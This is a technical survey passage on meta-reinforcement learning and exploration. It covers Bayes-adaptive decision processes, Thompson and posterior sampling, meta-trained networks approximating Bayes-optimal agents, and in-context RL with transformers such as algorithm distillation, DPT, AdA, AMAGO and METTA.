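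Norman and Clune point out that First-Explore's explore policy doesn't avoid negative rewards, so penalising a dangerous action has almost no effect on it. A robot cook trying out a new recipe might damage the kitchen or hurt someone during its exploring episodes. Any agent trained with $K>0$ would carry the same kind of risk if its first episodes take place in the real world. Norman and Clune propose adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's objective, so that it seeks information but is still penalised for harm.

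## Why training across tasks leads toward Bayes-optimal behaviour, 2019 to 2020

The recurrent networks of 2016 matched the Gittins index on short bandit problems without being given a rule for exploring. Bayesian decision theory offers an explanation. If a learner knows the distribution its tasks come from, the Bayes-optimal policy is the way of exploring and exploiting that has the highest expected total reward over a trial. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind argued that training across many tasks pushes a network towards this policy, and they tested the claim on problems small enough to solve exactly.

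### The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process

An agent that doesn't know which task it faces can keep a belief, which gives each possible task a probability. The belief starts as the prior, the distribution the tasks come from. After each step the agent revises it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of every task $M$ by how likely that task made the latest observation:

$$b_{t+1}(M) \;\propto\; b_t(M)\,P_M(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t).$$

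Adding the belief to the state gives the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, trace the idea to Richard Bellman in 1956 and James Martin in 1967. Its states are pairs $(s, b)$. The chance of reaching a new state, and the reward for an action, are averages over the tasks the agent still thinks possible:

$$P^+(s'\mid s,b,a)=\sum_M b(M)\,P_M(s'\mid s,a), \qquad R^+(s,b,a)=\sum_M b(M)\,R_M(s,a).$$

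Once an action has led to a new state and reward, Bayes' rule fixes the new belief. A planner who knows the prior therefore knows everything about this larger problem, even though the agent inside it doesn't know its task. The objective for a trial of $n$ episodes with $T$ steps each is

$$J^+(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1}\gamma^t R^+(s_t,b_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Under this objective, information has value only if it changes a later action and that action earns more.

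A trial of two pulls shows how this works. One arm always pays 0.55. The other pays 1 or 0, and the prior spreads its success rate evenly between 0 and 1, so it pays 0.5 on average. Taking the certain arm twice earns 1.10. Suppose the agent tries the uncertain arm first. After a success, Bayes' rule raises that arm's expected payoff to 2/3, and the agent pulls it again. After a failure the expected payoff drops to 1/3, and the agent takes the 0.55. The expected total is

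$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108,$$

so trying the uncertain arm is slightly better. It stays better as long as the certain arm pays less than 5/9. With only one pull left, the same belief favours the certain arm.

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, point out that a policy that knows the task in advance always does at least as well as the Bayes-optimal one. Bayes-optimal behaviour can therefore still have regret, but no policy that doesn't know the task in advance has less on average under the prior.

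Planning over every possible belief quickly becomes impractical. A two-armed bandit with payoffs of 0 or 1 has 1,771 possible sets of success and failure counts after 20 pulls, and ten arms with 100 pulls give about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Guez and colleagues built a planner that avoids listing them all. It repeatedly draws a task from the current belief and simulates an episode in it, building a tree of possible futures. They proved that the planner converges on the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. Limited to a second of planning per step, it earned 32.7 on the Grid10 benchmark, against 21.8 for the next best method. But the designer has to write down the prior, and the planner has to search again before every step. Meta-training moves that work into the outer loop. In 2025, BARL applied the Bayes-adaptive framework to the reasoning of language models.

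### Where Thompson sampling falls short

Thompson sampling acts on a single guess drawn from its belief. In the earlier example with a safe arm and an uncertain one, this lost little reward, but the loss can be much larger. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem much like Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, but with $k+1$ actions. Action $\theta$, drawn uniformly at random from 1 to $k$, always gives a reward of 1, and the others in that range always give 0. Action 0 gives $1/(2\theta)$, so pulling it once reveals $\theta$.

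Action 0 never pays more than one half, so it isn't the best action in any possible task, and Thompson sampling never picks it. It tries the ordinary actions one at a time until one pays. The good action is equally likely to turn up on any try from first to $k$th, so if the trial has at least $k$ pulls, the expected regret is $(k-1)/2$. Pulling action 0 first and the good action ever after costs

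$$1-\frac{1}{2k}\Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k\Big),$$

which is always below 1. With ten ordinary actions and 20 pulls, Thompson sampling earns 15.5 on average and the revealing policy 19.1. With 100 ordinary actions, the regrets are 49.5 and 0.97. With ten ordinary actions, the revealing action even pays more on the first pull than a blind guess does, 0.146 against 0.1. Thompson sampling still passes over it, because it asks only which action might be the best.

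In tasks with many steps, how long the agent keeps a guess also matters. Russo and colleagues use a row of states in which the agent starts in the middle and only one end gives a reward. An agent that draws a new guess at every step wanders at random and needs at least $2^N$ episodes before it can expect its first reward, where $N$ is the distance to either end. At a distance of 20, that is about a million episodes. An agent that draws one guess per episode walks straight to one end, so it knows which end gives the reward after a single episode. This second method is usually called posterior sampling, and it is far easier to compute than the Bayes-optimal policy because each episode needs a plan for only one ordinary task. However, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 survey, notes that methods of this kind cannot deliberately choose an action that only provides information.

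### Meta-training as a sampled version of the objective

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that meta-training is a Monte Carlo version of the Bayes-optimal objective, meaning that it estimates by sampling the average that $J^+$ defines exactly. The trainer draws $K$ tasks, runs the network for one trial on each, and changes the weights $\theta$ to raise

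$$\hat J(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\gamma^t r^{(k)}_t .$$

As $K$ grows, this approaches the true expected reward of the network's policy under the task distribution. Nobody computes a belief at any point. The belief enters because the network sees only its history, so it has to respond in the same way to every task that could have produced that history. For a history $h$ of pulls and rewards, the share of training trials that came from task $M$ is

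$$p(M\mid h)=\frac{p(M)\prod_i \pi(a_i\mid h_{i-1})\,P_M(r_i\mid a_i)}{\sum_{M'}p(M')\prod_i \pi(a_i\mid h_{i-1})\,P_{M'}(r_i\mid a_i)}=\frac{p(M)\prod_i P_M(r_i\mid a_i)}{\sum_{M'}p(M')\prod_i P_{M'}(r_i\mid a_i)}.$$

The policy's probabilities appear in every term and cancel, leaving Bayes' rule. The trials that share a history are therefore a sample from the correct belief, whatever exploration policy produced them.

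Suppose a trainer simulates three million trials, each with an arm whose success rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first pull succeeds in about 1.5 million trials, and a second pull of the same arm also succeeds in about one million of those. By fitting the average outcome, a network that learns to predict the second pull as accurately as possible after a first success will predict a 2/3 chance of success, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

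The kind of agent that meta-training produces depends on the outer loop's objective. Ortega and colleagues give one training template for a Thompson sampler and another for a Bayes-optimal agent. The first trains the network to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task. If arm A gives a reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 1 or 0 with equal chance, the expert picks B half the time, so a perfect imitator picks B with probability one half, as Thompson sampling does. The second template trains the network to maximize total return over the trial, as RL² does.

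The conclusion holds only if training finds the best weights, the network has enough memory, and the tasks it is used on come from the training distribution. In earlier experiments, the outer loop did not always find the best weights. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network could represent a much better policy than the one reinforcement learning found. In Norman and Clune's tasks, networks stopped exploring early, and a network that never takes an action gets no histories from which to learn what that action's reward means. The cancellation above applies only to histories that occur in training.

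The network needs enough memory to distinguish any two beliefs that require different actions. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) replaced their recurrent networks with ones that received only a window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode nearly restored the recurrent network's performance, while on others performance levelled off below it.

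### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

In their main experiment, Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on 14 families of tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, in which the network sees random observations and has to give probabilities for the next one. The observations were coin flips, draws from three categories, or numbers from an exponential or a normal distribution. The other four families were two-armed bandits with either 0-or-1 rewards or normally distributed rewards. Every run lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, with layers 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits. Training took 10 million steps for prediction and 100 million for bandits.

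The researchers trained ten networks on each family and ran them on 500 episodes. For prediction, they summed the divergence between the network's probabilities and the exact Bayesian ones. For bandits, they compared total reward, since several policies can be equally good. By both measures, the trained networks were nearly indistinguishable from the Bayesian solutions. In the examples they plotted, the match also held over 30 steps, although training episodes had only 20. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training, but all converged towards the Bayesian policy. They learned some parts of the episode before others.

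For bandits, Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices to pick the optimal arm, but this rule isn't always optimal in trials of fixed length. Lattimore (2015) gives counterexamples in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*. The rule is usually very close to optimal, so this barely affects the result, but a small gap between a network and the index doesn't by itself mean that the network is worse.

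A network could match the Bayesian agent's behaviour while computing something quite different inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether one agent could simulate the other. They treated both as machines that move from state to state as inputs arrive. For a bandit with 0-or-1 rewards, the Bayesian agent's state is four numbers, the successes and failures of each arm. The network's state is a list of 512 numbers. The test went as follows:

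1. Feed both agents the same inputs and record their states at each step.
2. Compress the network's states to as many dimensions as the Bayesian agent has, between two and four.
3. Train a small separate neural network, on 500 runs, to translate one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new runs, measure how far the translated states are from the real ones (state dissimilarity). Then place each translated state inside the other agent and measure how far its output is from the original agent's (output dissimilarity).

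Translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's worked well on both measures. Translating the Bayesian agent's states into the network's did not always produce the right outputs, probably because the network keeps more detail than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the Bayesian agent ends in the same state after either sequence, while the network may end in two different states. Training does not penalise this extra detail.

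State dissimilarity was a poor indicator of what training had done. It was often no higher for untrained networks than for trained ones, and on the bandits it was low before training began. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights maps almost every input history to a different memory state and so stores the history by accident. A flexible translator can then compute the relevant statistics from that history, just as it could count the heads and tails in a full log of coin flips. Low dissimilarity therefore shows that the information is present in the network, but gives little evidence of whether the network uses it. The output comparison is more informative, and the behavioural match is the strongest evidence of the three.

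The reviews published with the paper by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 raised other doubts. One reviewer couldn't tell how much of the structural result came from the translating network, which had three hidden layers. Another noted that every test used the same task families as training, where one would expect a match, and guessed that the extra detail in the networks' states might produce different behaviour on new families. A third called the amount of training "eye-watering" for such simple functions and said that success on a two-armed bandit was no evidence about harder problems. These objections limit the result to small tasks with ample training, which is roughly the scope Mikulik and colleagues describe.

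### VariBAD: learning the belief explicitly

RL² trains a network without specifying what it should remember. VariBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues, instead trains one part of the system to represent the belief and another to act on it. A recurrent encoder reads the trial so far and outputs a mean and a variance for each of a few hidden numbers $m$ that represent the task. A decoder uses $m$ to predict states and rewards. A policy receives the current state together with the means and variances, so its actions can depend on the encoder's uncertainty as well as its best estimate of the task.

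The encoder and decoder learn by maximising, at each step $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H^+}\mid m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big),$$

where $\tau_{:t}$ is the experience up to step $t$, $H^+$ is the length of the whole trial, and $q$ is the encoder's belief. The first term is high when $m$ allows the decoder to predict the entire trial, including the part that hasn't happened yet, which is available during training. The KL term measures how far the belief has moved in one step, and penalises moves that don't improve the predictions. The policy trains on reward, as usual. In their experiments Zintgraf and colleagues did not let the reward signal change the encoder, which sped up training and kept the two goals from interfering. Without the decoder and its training objective, the method reduces to RL².

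VariBAD was first tested on a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has 15 steps per episode, with four episodes per trial. It loses 0.1 for each step outside the goal cell and gains 1 for each step in it. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible cells in an efficient order, and from the second episode on it goes straight to the goal, matching an agent that knew the location from the start. Posterior sampling guesses a cell, takes the shortest path there, and guesses again, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. It needs six episodes to reach the optimal policy's level, which VariBAD reached by the third.

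Outer-loop training on a 25-cell grid brought both VariBAD and RL² very close to the Bayes-optimal score on average, but VariBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal behaviour in only 4 of 20 training runs, and RL² in none. In the other runs, the agents left some cells unexplored until the second episode, and those cells weren't all on one shortest path. When the agents continued into a fifth and sixth episode, RL²'s score fell, while VariBAD's stayed level because its belief had already settled on one goal.

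The larger tests used simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, which had to run forwards or backwards, run at an unknown target speed, or walk with randomly altered bodies. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first one. VariBAD did almost as well as a policy that was given the task description, while RL² did worse on one of the direction tasks and learned less stably. PEARL, a method close to posterior sampling, did well only from the third episode, because a wrong guess about the task could send the robot the wrong way for a whole episode. E-MAML and a related gradient method did poorly at the start, but they were not designed to earn reward in a single episode.

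These are averages over five training runs. On the walking task, Zintgraf and colleagues used the VariBAD model from halfway through training because its performance fell after that. PEARL needed far less experience in training. An explicit belief doesn't guarantee exploration. In Norman and Clune's tasks where exploring lowered reward at first, VariBAD did no better than RL².

### Three meanings of "regret-optimal"

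Papers can mean quite different things when they call a policy regret-optimal. $R_M(n)$ is a policy's expected regret on task $M$ after $n$ pulls, and $K$ is now the number of arms.

| Meaning | Quantity | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average regret | $\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}[R_M(n)]$ | The best result on average over tasks from the prior $p$ |
| Lowest worst-case regret | $\max_M R_M(n)$ | The smallest loss on whichever task is hardest for the policy; no policy gets below the order of $\sqrt{Kn}$ |
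| Logarithmic growth | $R_M(n)/\log n$ as $n\to\infty$, for each fixed $M$ | Regret that grows no faster than $\log n$ on every task, with the smallest possible constant |

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins set logarithmic growth in regret as the standard in 1985. For normally distributed rewards, Lattimore gives the rate as the sum of $\log(n)/\Delta_i$ over the worse arms, where $\Delta_i$ is how much arm $i$ falls short of the best. Any policy that keeps regret low on every possible set of payoffs must eventually lose about that much, because it has to keep checking the arms that look bad.

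Meta-training optimises only for low average regret, because the outer loop adds up reward over tasks from one distribution. It does not optimise for the worst task or for slow regret growth in trials longer than those used in training. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore be right to abandon an arm for good, even when that arm may be the best.

Suppose arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays 1 with a success rate of either 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely. Play never ends, and each pull counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Pulling A forever is worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. Trying B once, then staying with it after a success or returning to A after a failure, is worth about 6.9, so the agent should try B. If that first pull fails, the chance that B is the good kind falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Now suppose that one more pull of B would reveal its type for certain, which is better than the agent can really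 hope for. Even then, continuing would be worth only

$$0.18 + 9\,(0.1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.6) = 5.85,$$

which is less than 6. The agent goes back to A, learns nothing more about B, and never returns. In one trial in twenty, B was the better arm and the agent dropped it after one unlucky pull. From then on it loses 0.3 on every pull, so its undiscounted regret grows in a straight line. UCB would come back to B again and again, because its bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing, and so it would meet Lai and Robbins's standard. But with this discount, it would also earn less.

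With independent arms and any discounting of rewards, the best policy always has some probability of settling on a worse arm, as Francetich and Kreps (2023) note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*. Brezzi and Lai (2000) had studied the same effect in economics in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*.

The standards agree more closely when the agent doesn't discount and knows how long the trial will last. For two arms with normally distributed rewards and priors, Lattimore proved that the Bayes-optimal policy also has logarithmic regret, and worst-case regret within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the best possible. This is possible because the agent explores more when the trial is longer. Near the end, its index for each arm shrinks towards the arm's plain average, while UCB's index keeps growing.

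A network trained on 100 pulls can show regret rising in a straight line over 10,000 pulls even if training succeeded, because the network may be doing exactly what is best for 100. The right test of training compares the network's average regret with that of a Bayes-optimal or near-optimal policy, at the training length and on the training distribution, as Mikulik and colleagues did.

### When the prior is wrong

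The task distribution used in training acts as the network's prior. The argument for Bayes-optimality no longer applies when the network is given tasks from a different distribution. For example, Wang and colleagues found that training on linked arms made their networks worse on independent ones.

Even a network that has learned perfectly can have high regret when the tasks it meets in use differ from those in training. In the earlier example, arm A always pays 0.6 and arm B always pays 1 or always pays 0. If B pays 1 in only one training task out of a hundred, then over 100 pulls, never trying B has an average regret of 0.4 and trying it first has an average regret of 0.59, so the Bayes-optimal policy is to ignore B. If the network is then used on tasks where B pays 1 half the time, its average regret is 20 per trial, while trying B once at the start would have reduced it to 0.3.

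More experience doesn't fix this, because the agent in this example never pulls B and so never changes its belief about B. In long trials, evidence usually outweighs a mistaken prior, but Lattimore points out that a bandit agent collects its own data, so one first has to prove that it pulls the best arm often enough. Bayes' rule also can't recover a task to which the prior gives zero probability. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) studied Thompson sampling when the learner chooses between two models of the world, both of which may be wrong. They found that its belief can converge on a single model or keep shifting forever, in which case its choices keep varying even with unlimited data.

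A further problem is that a trained network has learned to respond only to the kinds of history that came up in training, and on others its output could be anything. An exact Bayesian agent with the wrong prior would still update correctly from it. Zintgraf and colleagues expect VariBAD to fail in two ways on unfamiliar tasks. The encoder's belief will be wrong, and the policy won't be able to act well on a belief unlike any it has seen. The standard evaluation protocol that Hoppmann and Scholz set out doesn't check for either failure, because its test tasks are new to the network but come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

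Ortega and colleagues warn that training on expected loss can produce brittle strategies. In the example, a rare task adds so little to the average that ignoring it is optimal. The trainer can guard against this by making such tasks more common in training than expected in use. If B pays 1 in one training task out of ten, the best policy over 100 pulls is to try B first. If good B arms then occur in only one task in a hundred, the extra pull loses an average of about 0.19 per trial. If they occur in one task in two, it gains an average of 19.7.

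## Transformers that learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm from context, 2022 to 2026

RL² and VariBAD had to fit everything they learned about a task into a recurrent hidden state of fixed size. From 2022, more researchers turned to transformers, which keep a record of past steps and refer to it when choosing an action. *Reward Is Enough* (2025), a paper on language models, credits a DeepMind group with coining the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for this kind of adaptation. Most of the work trained small models from scratch on games or simulated robots.

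### What attention changes

A recurrent network decides at every step what to write into its hidden state, before it knows which details will matter. A transformer stores an entry for every step and decides later what to read. Each entry $i$ has a key $k_i$, which works like a label, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content. At step $t$ the network computes a query $q_t$ and returns an average of the stored values, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

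$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad w_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key and query vectors. This operation is called attention.

In a bandit problem, an attention layer's keys could mark which arm the agent pulled and its values could hold the rewards. A query that strongly matches arm A's keys then gives equal weight to every pull of A and almost none to the rest, so the lookup returns approximately A's average reward. A second lookup can return the share of all pulls that went to A. The UCB rule needs only these two quantities and the total number of pulls so far, though training may not find weights that compute them.

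The record has a maximum length, the context length, and the oldest steps drop out once it is full. Long trials also take much more computation, because attention compares each new step with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a trial roughly quadruples the computation.

### Algorithm distillation: copying a whole learning history

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a long record of an agent getting better at one task. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used these records as training data:

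1. Draw a task and train a fresh agent on it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm until it stops improving. Save every observation, action and reward.
2. Repeat this for thousands of tasks.
3. Cut stretches of several consecutive episodes from the saved histories, and train one transformer to predict each action from everything before it in the stretch.
4. Put the transformer in a new task with an empty context. It picks actions, the results go into the context, and the weights stay fixed.

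Step 3 minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a^{(n)}_t\mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\,o^{(n)}_t\big),$$

where $n$ runs over the tasks, $h$ is the history so far and $o$ is the current observation. Reward appears only as an input. In a saved history, the agent usually plays a little better than it did a few episodes before, so a model that predicts its next action well has to play a little better than its context shows. When the context holds the model's own play, this produces improvement from episode to episode. The model copies its exploration from the source algorithm, which explored early in each history.

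Laskin and colleagues tested whether the learning histories mattered by training the same transformer only on expert play. This data contained no improvement for the model to copy, and in most settings the model neither explored nor got better.

The first test was a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls, with UCB as the source algorithm. In training, reward favoured the odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time, and the distilled model and RL² both did well on problems like these. When reward favoured the even-numbered arms just as often, the distilled model did nearly as well as UCB, and RL² failed. This is probably because UCB treats all arms alike, so a model trained on its histories learns a rule that doesn't depend on which arms tend to be good. RL² was trained on reward, so it probably learned to favour the odd-numbered arms.

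In the larger tests, the agent could find a hidden goal only through reward. In Dark Room, the agent knows its position on a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps per episode. Dark Key-to-Door adds an invisible key that the agent must find before an invisible door. This makes 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. In Watermaze, the agent searches for the goal in a three-dimensional space that it sees as images. On the grid tasks, algorithm distillation matched the final performance of RL², which was trained for a billion steps. On Watermaze, it came within 13 per cent of RL²'s final performance.

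The transformer also learned from much less data than the source algorithm it had copied, though the source reached a slightly higher final score. On the grid tasks, the source ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and pooled what they learned, while each saved history held only one copy's experience. Each history therefore showed improvement that had taken data from all 100 copies, and the transformer learned to produce similar improvement from its own data alone. Keeping only every tenth episode of a single agent's history also produced a faster learner.

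Laskin and colleagues found that the context had to span two to four episodes for near-optimal learning, yet they ran the model for 1,000 episodes on the grid tasks. A short context can support such a long trial because the recent episodes show how well the model now plays, and it continues from there. A short context is less suited to keeping a record of failures. If the agent ruled out a corner of the room ten episodes ago, that episode is no longer in the context.

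### The decision-pretrained transformer: learning from the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer without any learning histories. Their decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, works as follows:

1. Draw a task and collect a sample of experience $D$ from it, with any policy, even a random one.
2. Pick a state $s$ in the same task and find the best action $a^*$ there. The trainer can do this because it has full access to the training tasks.
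3. Train the transformer to predict $a^*$ from $s$ and the first $j$ steps of the sample, for every $j$, by minimising $-\sum_j\log M_\theta(a^*\mid s,D_j)$.
4. In a new task, begin with an empty sample. Draw each action at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and add the results to the sample.

DPT explores because it is uncertain about the label, even though no label shows an agent exploring. Its training follows Ortega and colleagues' template for imitating an expert who knows the task, so a perfectly trained DPT acts as a Thompson sampler on bandits. Exploring this way requires the random draw in step 4. When Lee and colleagues gave the model a fixed dataset and no chance to gather more data, they had it take the most probable action instead.

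On five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 pulls. Lee and colleagues also tested it in a 10-by-10 Dark Room on 20 goals that it hadn't seen in training. Given samples of random play with an average total reward of 1.1, it averaged 61.5. When it had to gather its own experience, it solved new tasks faster than algorithm distillation and ended with higher reward than RL².

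DPT can also do better than the policy that gathered its data. Lee and colleagues trained it on linear bandits, in which a few hidden numbers determine the payoffs of all the arms, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. A version of Thompson sampling that ignored this link gathered the data. DPT learned from the labels to use the link, clearly beat Thompson sampling, and nearly matched LinUCB, an algorithm that is given the arms' features in advance. In Dark Room, labels from agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning worked about as well as exact labels, which are often unavailable.

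Lee and colleagues proved that DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling if the model fits the training distribution perfectly, the training samples cover the histories it will meet, and the policy that gathered the samples reacted only to what it had observed in the task so far. The third condition makes the policy's probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule. If an expert who knew the task had gathered the samples, the expert's choice of an arm would itself be evidence for that arm. A second DPT, trained on samples that included expert play, behaved differently and more strongly favored arms with many pulls.

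For tasks with many steps, the proof covers a modified model that also reads its own states and actions from earlier in the current episode. This lets it keep one guess about the task for the whole episode, as posterior sampling does. Lee and colleagues describe the original version as a convenient approximation of the modified one.

The proof implies that average regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, in a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions, grows no faster than about $C H^{3/2} S\sqrt{AK}$. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio between a task's probability in use and its probability in training. If some task is ten times as common in use as in training, the bound becomes ten times looser. If training left the task out, there is no bound.

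In October 2026, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, checked whether trained models meet two conditions that the theory implies for bandits. The first is that the order of past pulls shouldn't matter, nor anything else beyond each arm's number of pulls and total reward. The second concerns imagined futures. If a model with history $D_n$ generates $m$ further pulls from its own predictions, its action probabilities afterwards must on average equal its present ones:

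$$\mathbb E\big[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\big]=\pi(a\mid D_n).$$

A Bayesian can't expect its belief to drift in a known direction, since it would already have moved there.

DPT failed every test of the first condition, across three kinds of bandit and 5,000 sampled environments per test. The original model doesn't predict rewards, so it can't simulate futures, and Chen and colleagues built two variants that predict them. Both variants also violated the second condition, one in every setting and the other in all but two. Making the network invariant to the order of its history didn't eliminate the failures.

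With 5,000 samples, this kind of test can detect very small departures, so the tiny p-values show that the departures are real but not that they are large. One variant failed the tests even though its regret on normally distributed bandits stayed close to that of Thompson sampling. The theorem therefore describes an ideal that trained models only approach, and a good regret curve doesn't prove that a model has reached it.

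### Adaptive Agent: exploration found by reward

Even a perfectly trained DPT would fail on Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed problem. DPT is trained to predict the best arm, and the informative arm is never the best one, so DPT would never pull it. Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull it because it was trained on reward.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used the RL² method to train a large transformer on a very large family of tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The paper calls one attempt at a task a trial and a series of attempts an episode, the reverse of Duan and colleagues' usage. Hoppmann and Scholz treat the resulting agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), as the end point of the line of research that began with RL² and MAML.

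AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that it sees through a first-person camera. Each task has a goal, such as bringing two objects together, and hidden rules. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come close. The agent has to experiment to find out which combinations help, and a wrong one can destroy an object it needs. There are more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

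In training, the agent plays between one and six episodes of a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and receives reward only while the goal condition holds. A curriculum and a teacher made this training workable. The curriculum keeps an archive of tasks with high estimated regret in the final episode, meaning the agent still has something to learn on them after adapting. For its first four billion steps, the agent also learns to match the action probabilities of the teacher, a smaller model that is already trained. The main single-player agent had 353 million weights, 169 million of them in the transformer, and trained for 100 billion steps.

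On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, AdA scored higher with more episodes on over 80 per cent of tasks. It kept improving up to 13 episodes, although it had trained on only six. With only one episode, it scored as well as an agent trained solely on single episodes.

The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to people and to AdA. Both improved over repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as steeply, especially over the first few. AdA also scored higher, but that lead is harder to interpret because the human players reported lag. People solved some tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a kind of tool use that is very rare in XLand.

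Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. The gap was wider for the larger network and on the tasks where agents scored worst. Sampling training tasks uniformly instead of using a curriculum gave much lower scores.

### AMAGO and the length of the context

AdA needed more computation than most laboratories have. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023), in *AMAGO*, looked for a way to train on reward over long histories with less computation. AMAGO learns off-policy, meaning that it saves past trials, including those played by earlier versions of the agent, and trains on them repeatedly. One transformer reads a whole trial at once, and its output feeds a part that chooses actions and a part that estimates future reward. All three train together.

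Earlier methods mostly kept the discount factor at 0.99 or below because higher values made training unstable. AMAGO trains with many discount factors in parallel and usually chooses actions using a discount factor of at least 0.999. At 0.999, a reward 400 steps ahead keeps about 67 per cent of its value, compared with about 2 per cent at 0.99.

Grigsby and colleagues tuned AMAGO on one of the 39 memory tasks in the POPGym benchmark and used the same settings for the rest. On a scale where 0 is the worst earlier method on a task and 1 is the best, AMAGO averaged 0.95. On nine tasks that depend on exact recall, it scored 0.999, against 0.19 for the best recurrent agent. In another test, AMAGO had to remember its first observation until the last step, and it succeeded at lengths of up to 10,000 steps, the limit of the graphics card's memory.

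The AMAGO paper repeated algorithm distillation on a version of Dark Key-to-Door. AMAGO adapted within 500 steps, and the distilled model took several thousand steps longer. The distilled model can only learn at about the pace shown in its training histories, while training an agent on reward favors faster adaptation.

Training on reward works only if the agent sometimes finds reward. In a 30-by-30 maze with up to three goals to visit in order, AMAGO at first learned nothing. Grigsby and colleagues then relabelled failed runs. If the agent had reached a different location, they replayed the run as though that location had been a goal, which turned the failure into a successful example. With this change, AMAGO learned the task.

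Grigsby and colleagues call context length an agent's most important bottleneck, because it sets an upper bound on memory and adaptation. AdA's experiments support this and suggest that agents use less of their memory than its theoretical reach implies. The type of transformer AdA uses can in theory draw on more steps than it stores, because each stored entry summarises earlier ones. Its scores kept rising as this theoretical reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though trials lasted at most 1,500 steps, evidently because the network could use explicitly stored information more easily than summarised information.

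A longer context doesn't always help. On a set of simulated robot tasks that need little memory, AMAGO's success on new tasks fell slightly as the context grew, while its training performance hardly changed, which suggests overfitting. Longer histories also take more computation for language models that read their past attempts as text. *Downstream-Aware Context Selection for Online In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Chandra, 2026) trimmed the history given to such an agent on simulated science tasks. This cut token use by 52.1 per cent, and the average return was 96.06, compared with 95.50 for the full history.

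### METTA: when agents repeat the same search

An agent can fail to use its earlier episodes even when they are in its context. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, October 2026) reports this failure in a maze of 7 by 7 cells. The agent has ten episodes of up to 500 steps to find a fixed goal at least ten steps from the start, and the only reward is 1 for reaching it. A good agent would search new corridors after each failure, but two earlier transformer agents, TrMRL (2022) and ECET (2025), tended to go down the same ones again.

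METTA replaces attention over every step with two kinds of memory. Within an episode, a small neural network serves as the memory, and the agent changes that network's weights $\mathcal M$ as it acts. At each step it computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ and makes one gradient step that teaches the small network to produce the value from the key:

$$\mathcal M_t=\mathcal M_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla_{\mathcal M}\,\tfrac12\big\|f_{\mathcal M_{t-1}}(k_t)-v_t\big\|^2 .$$

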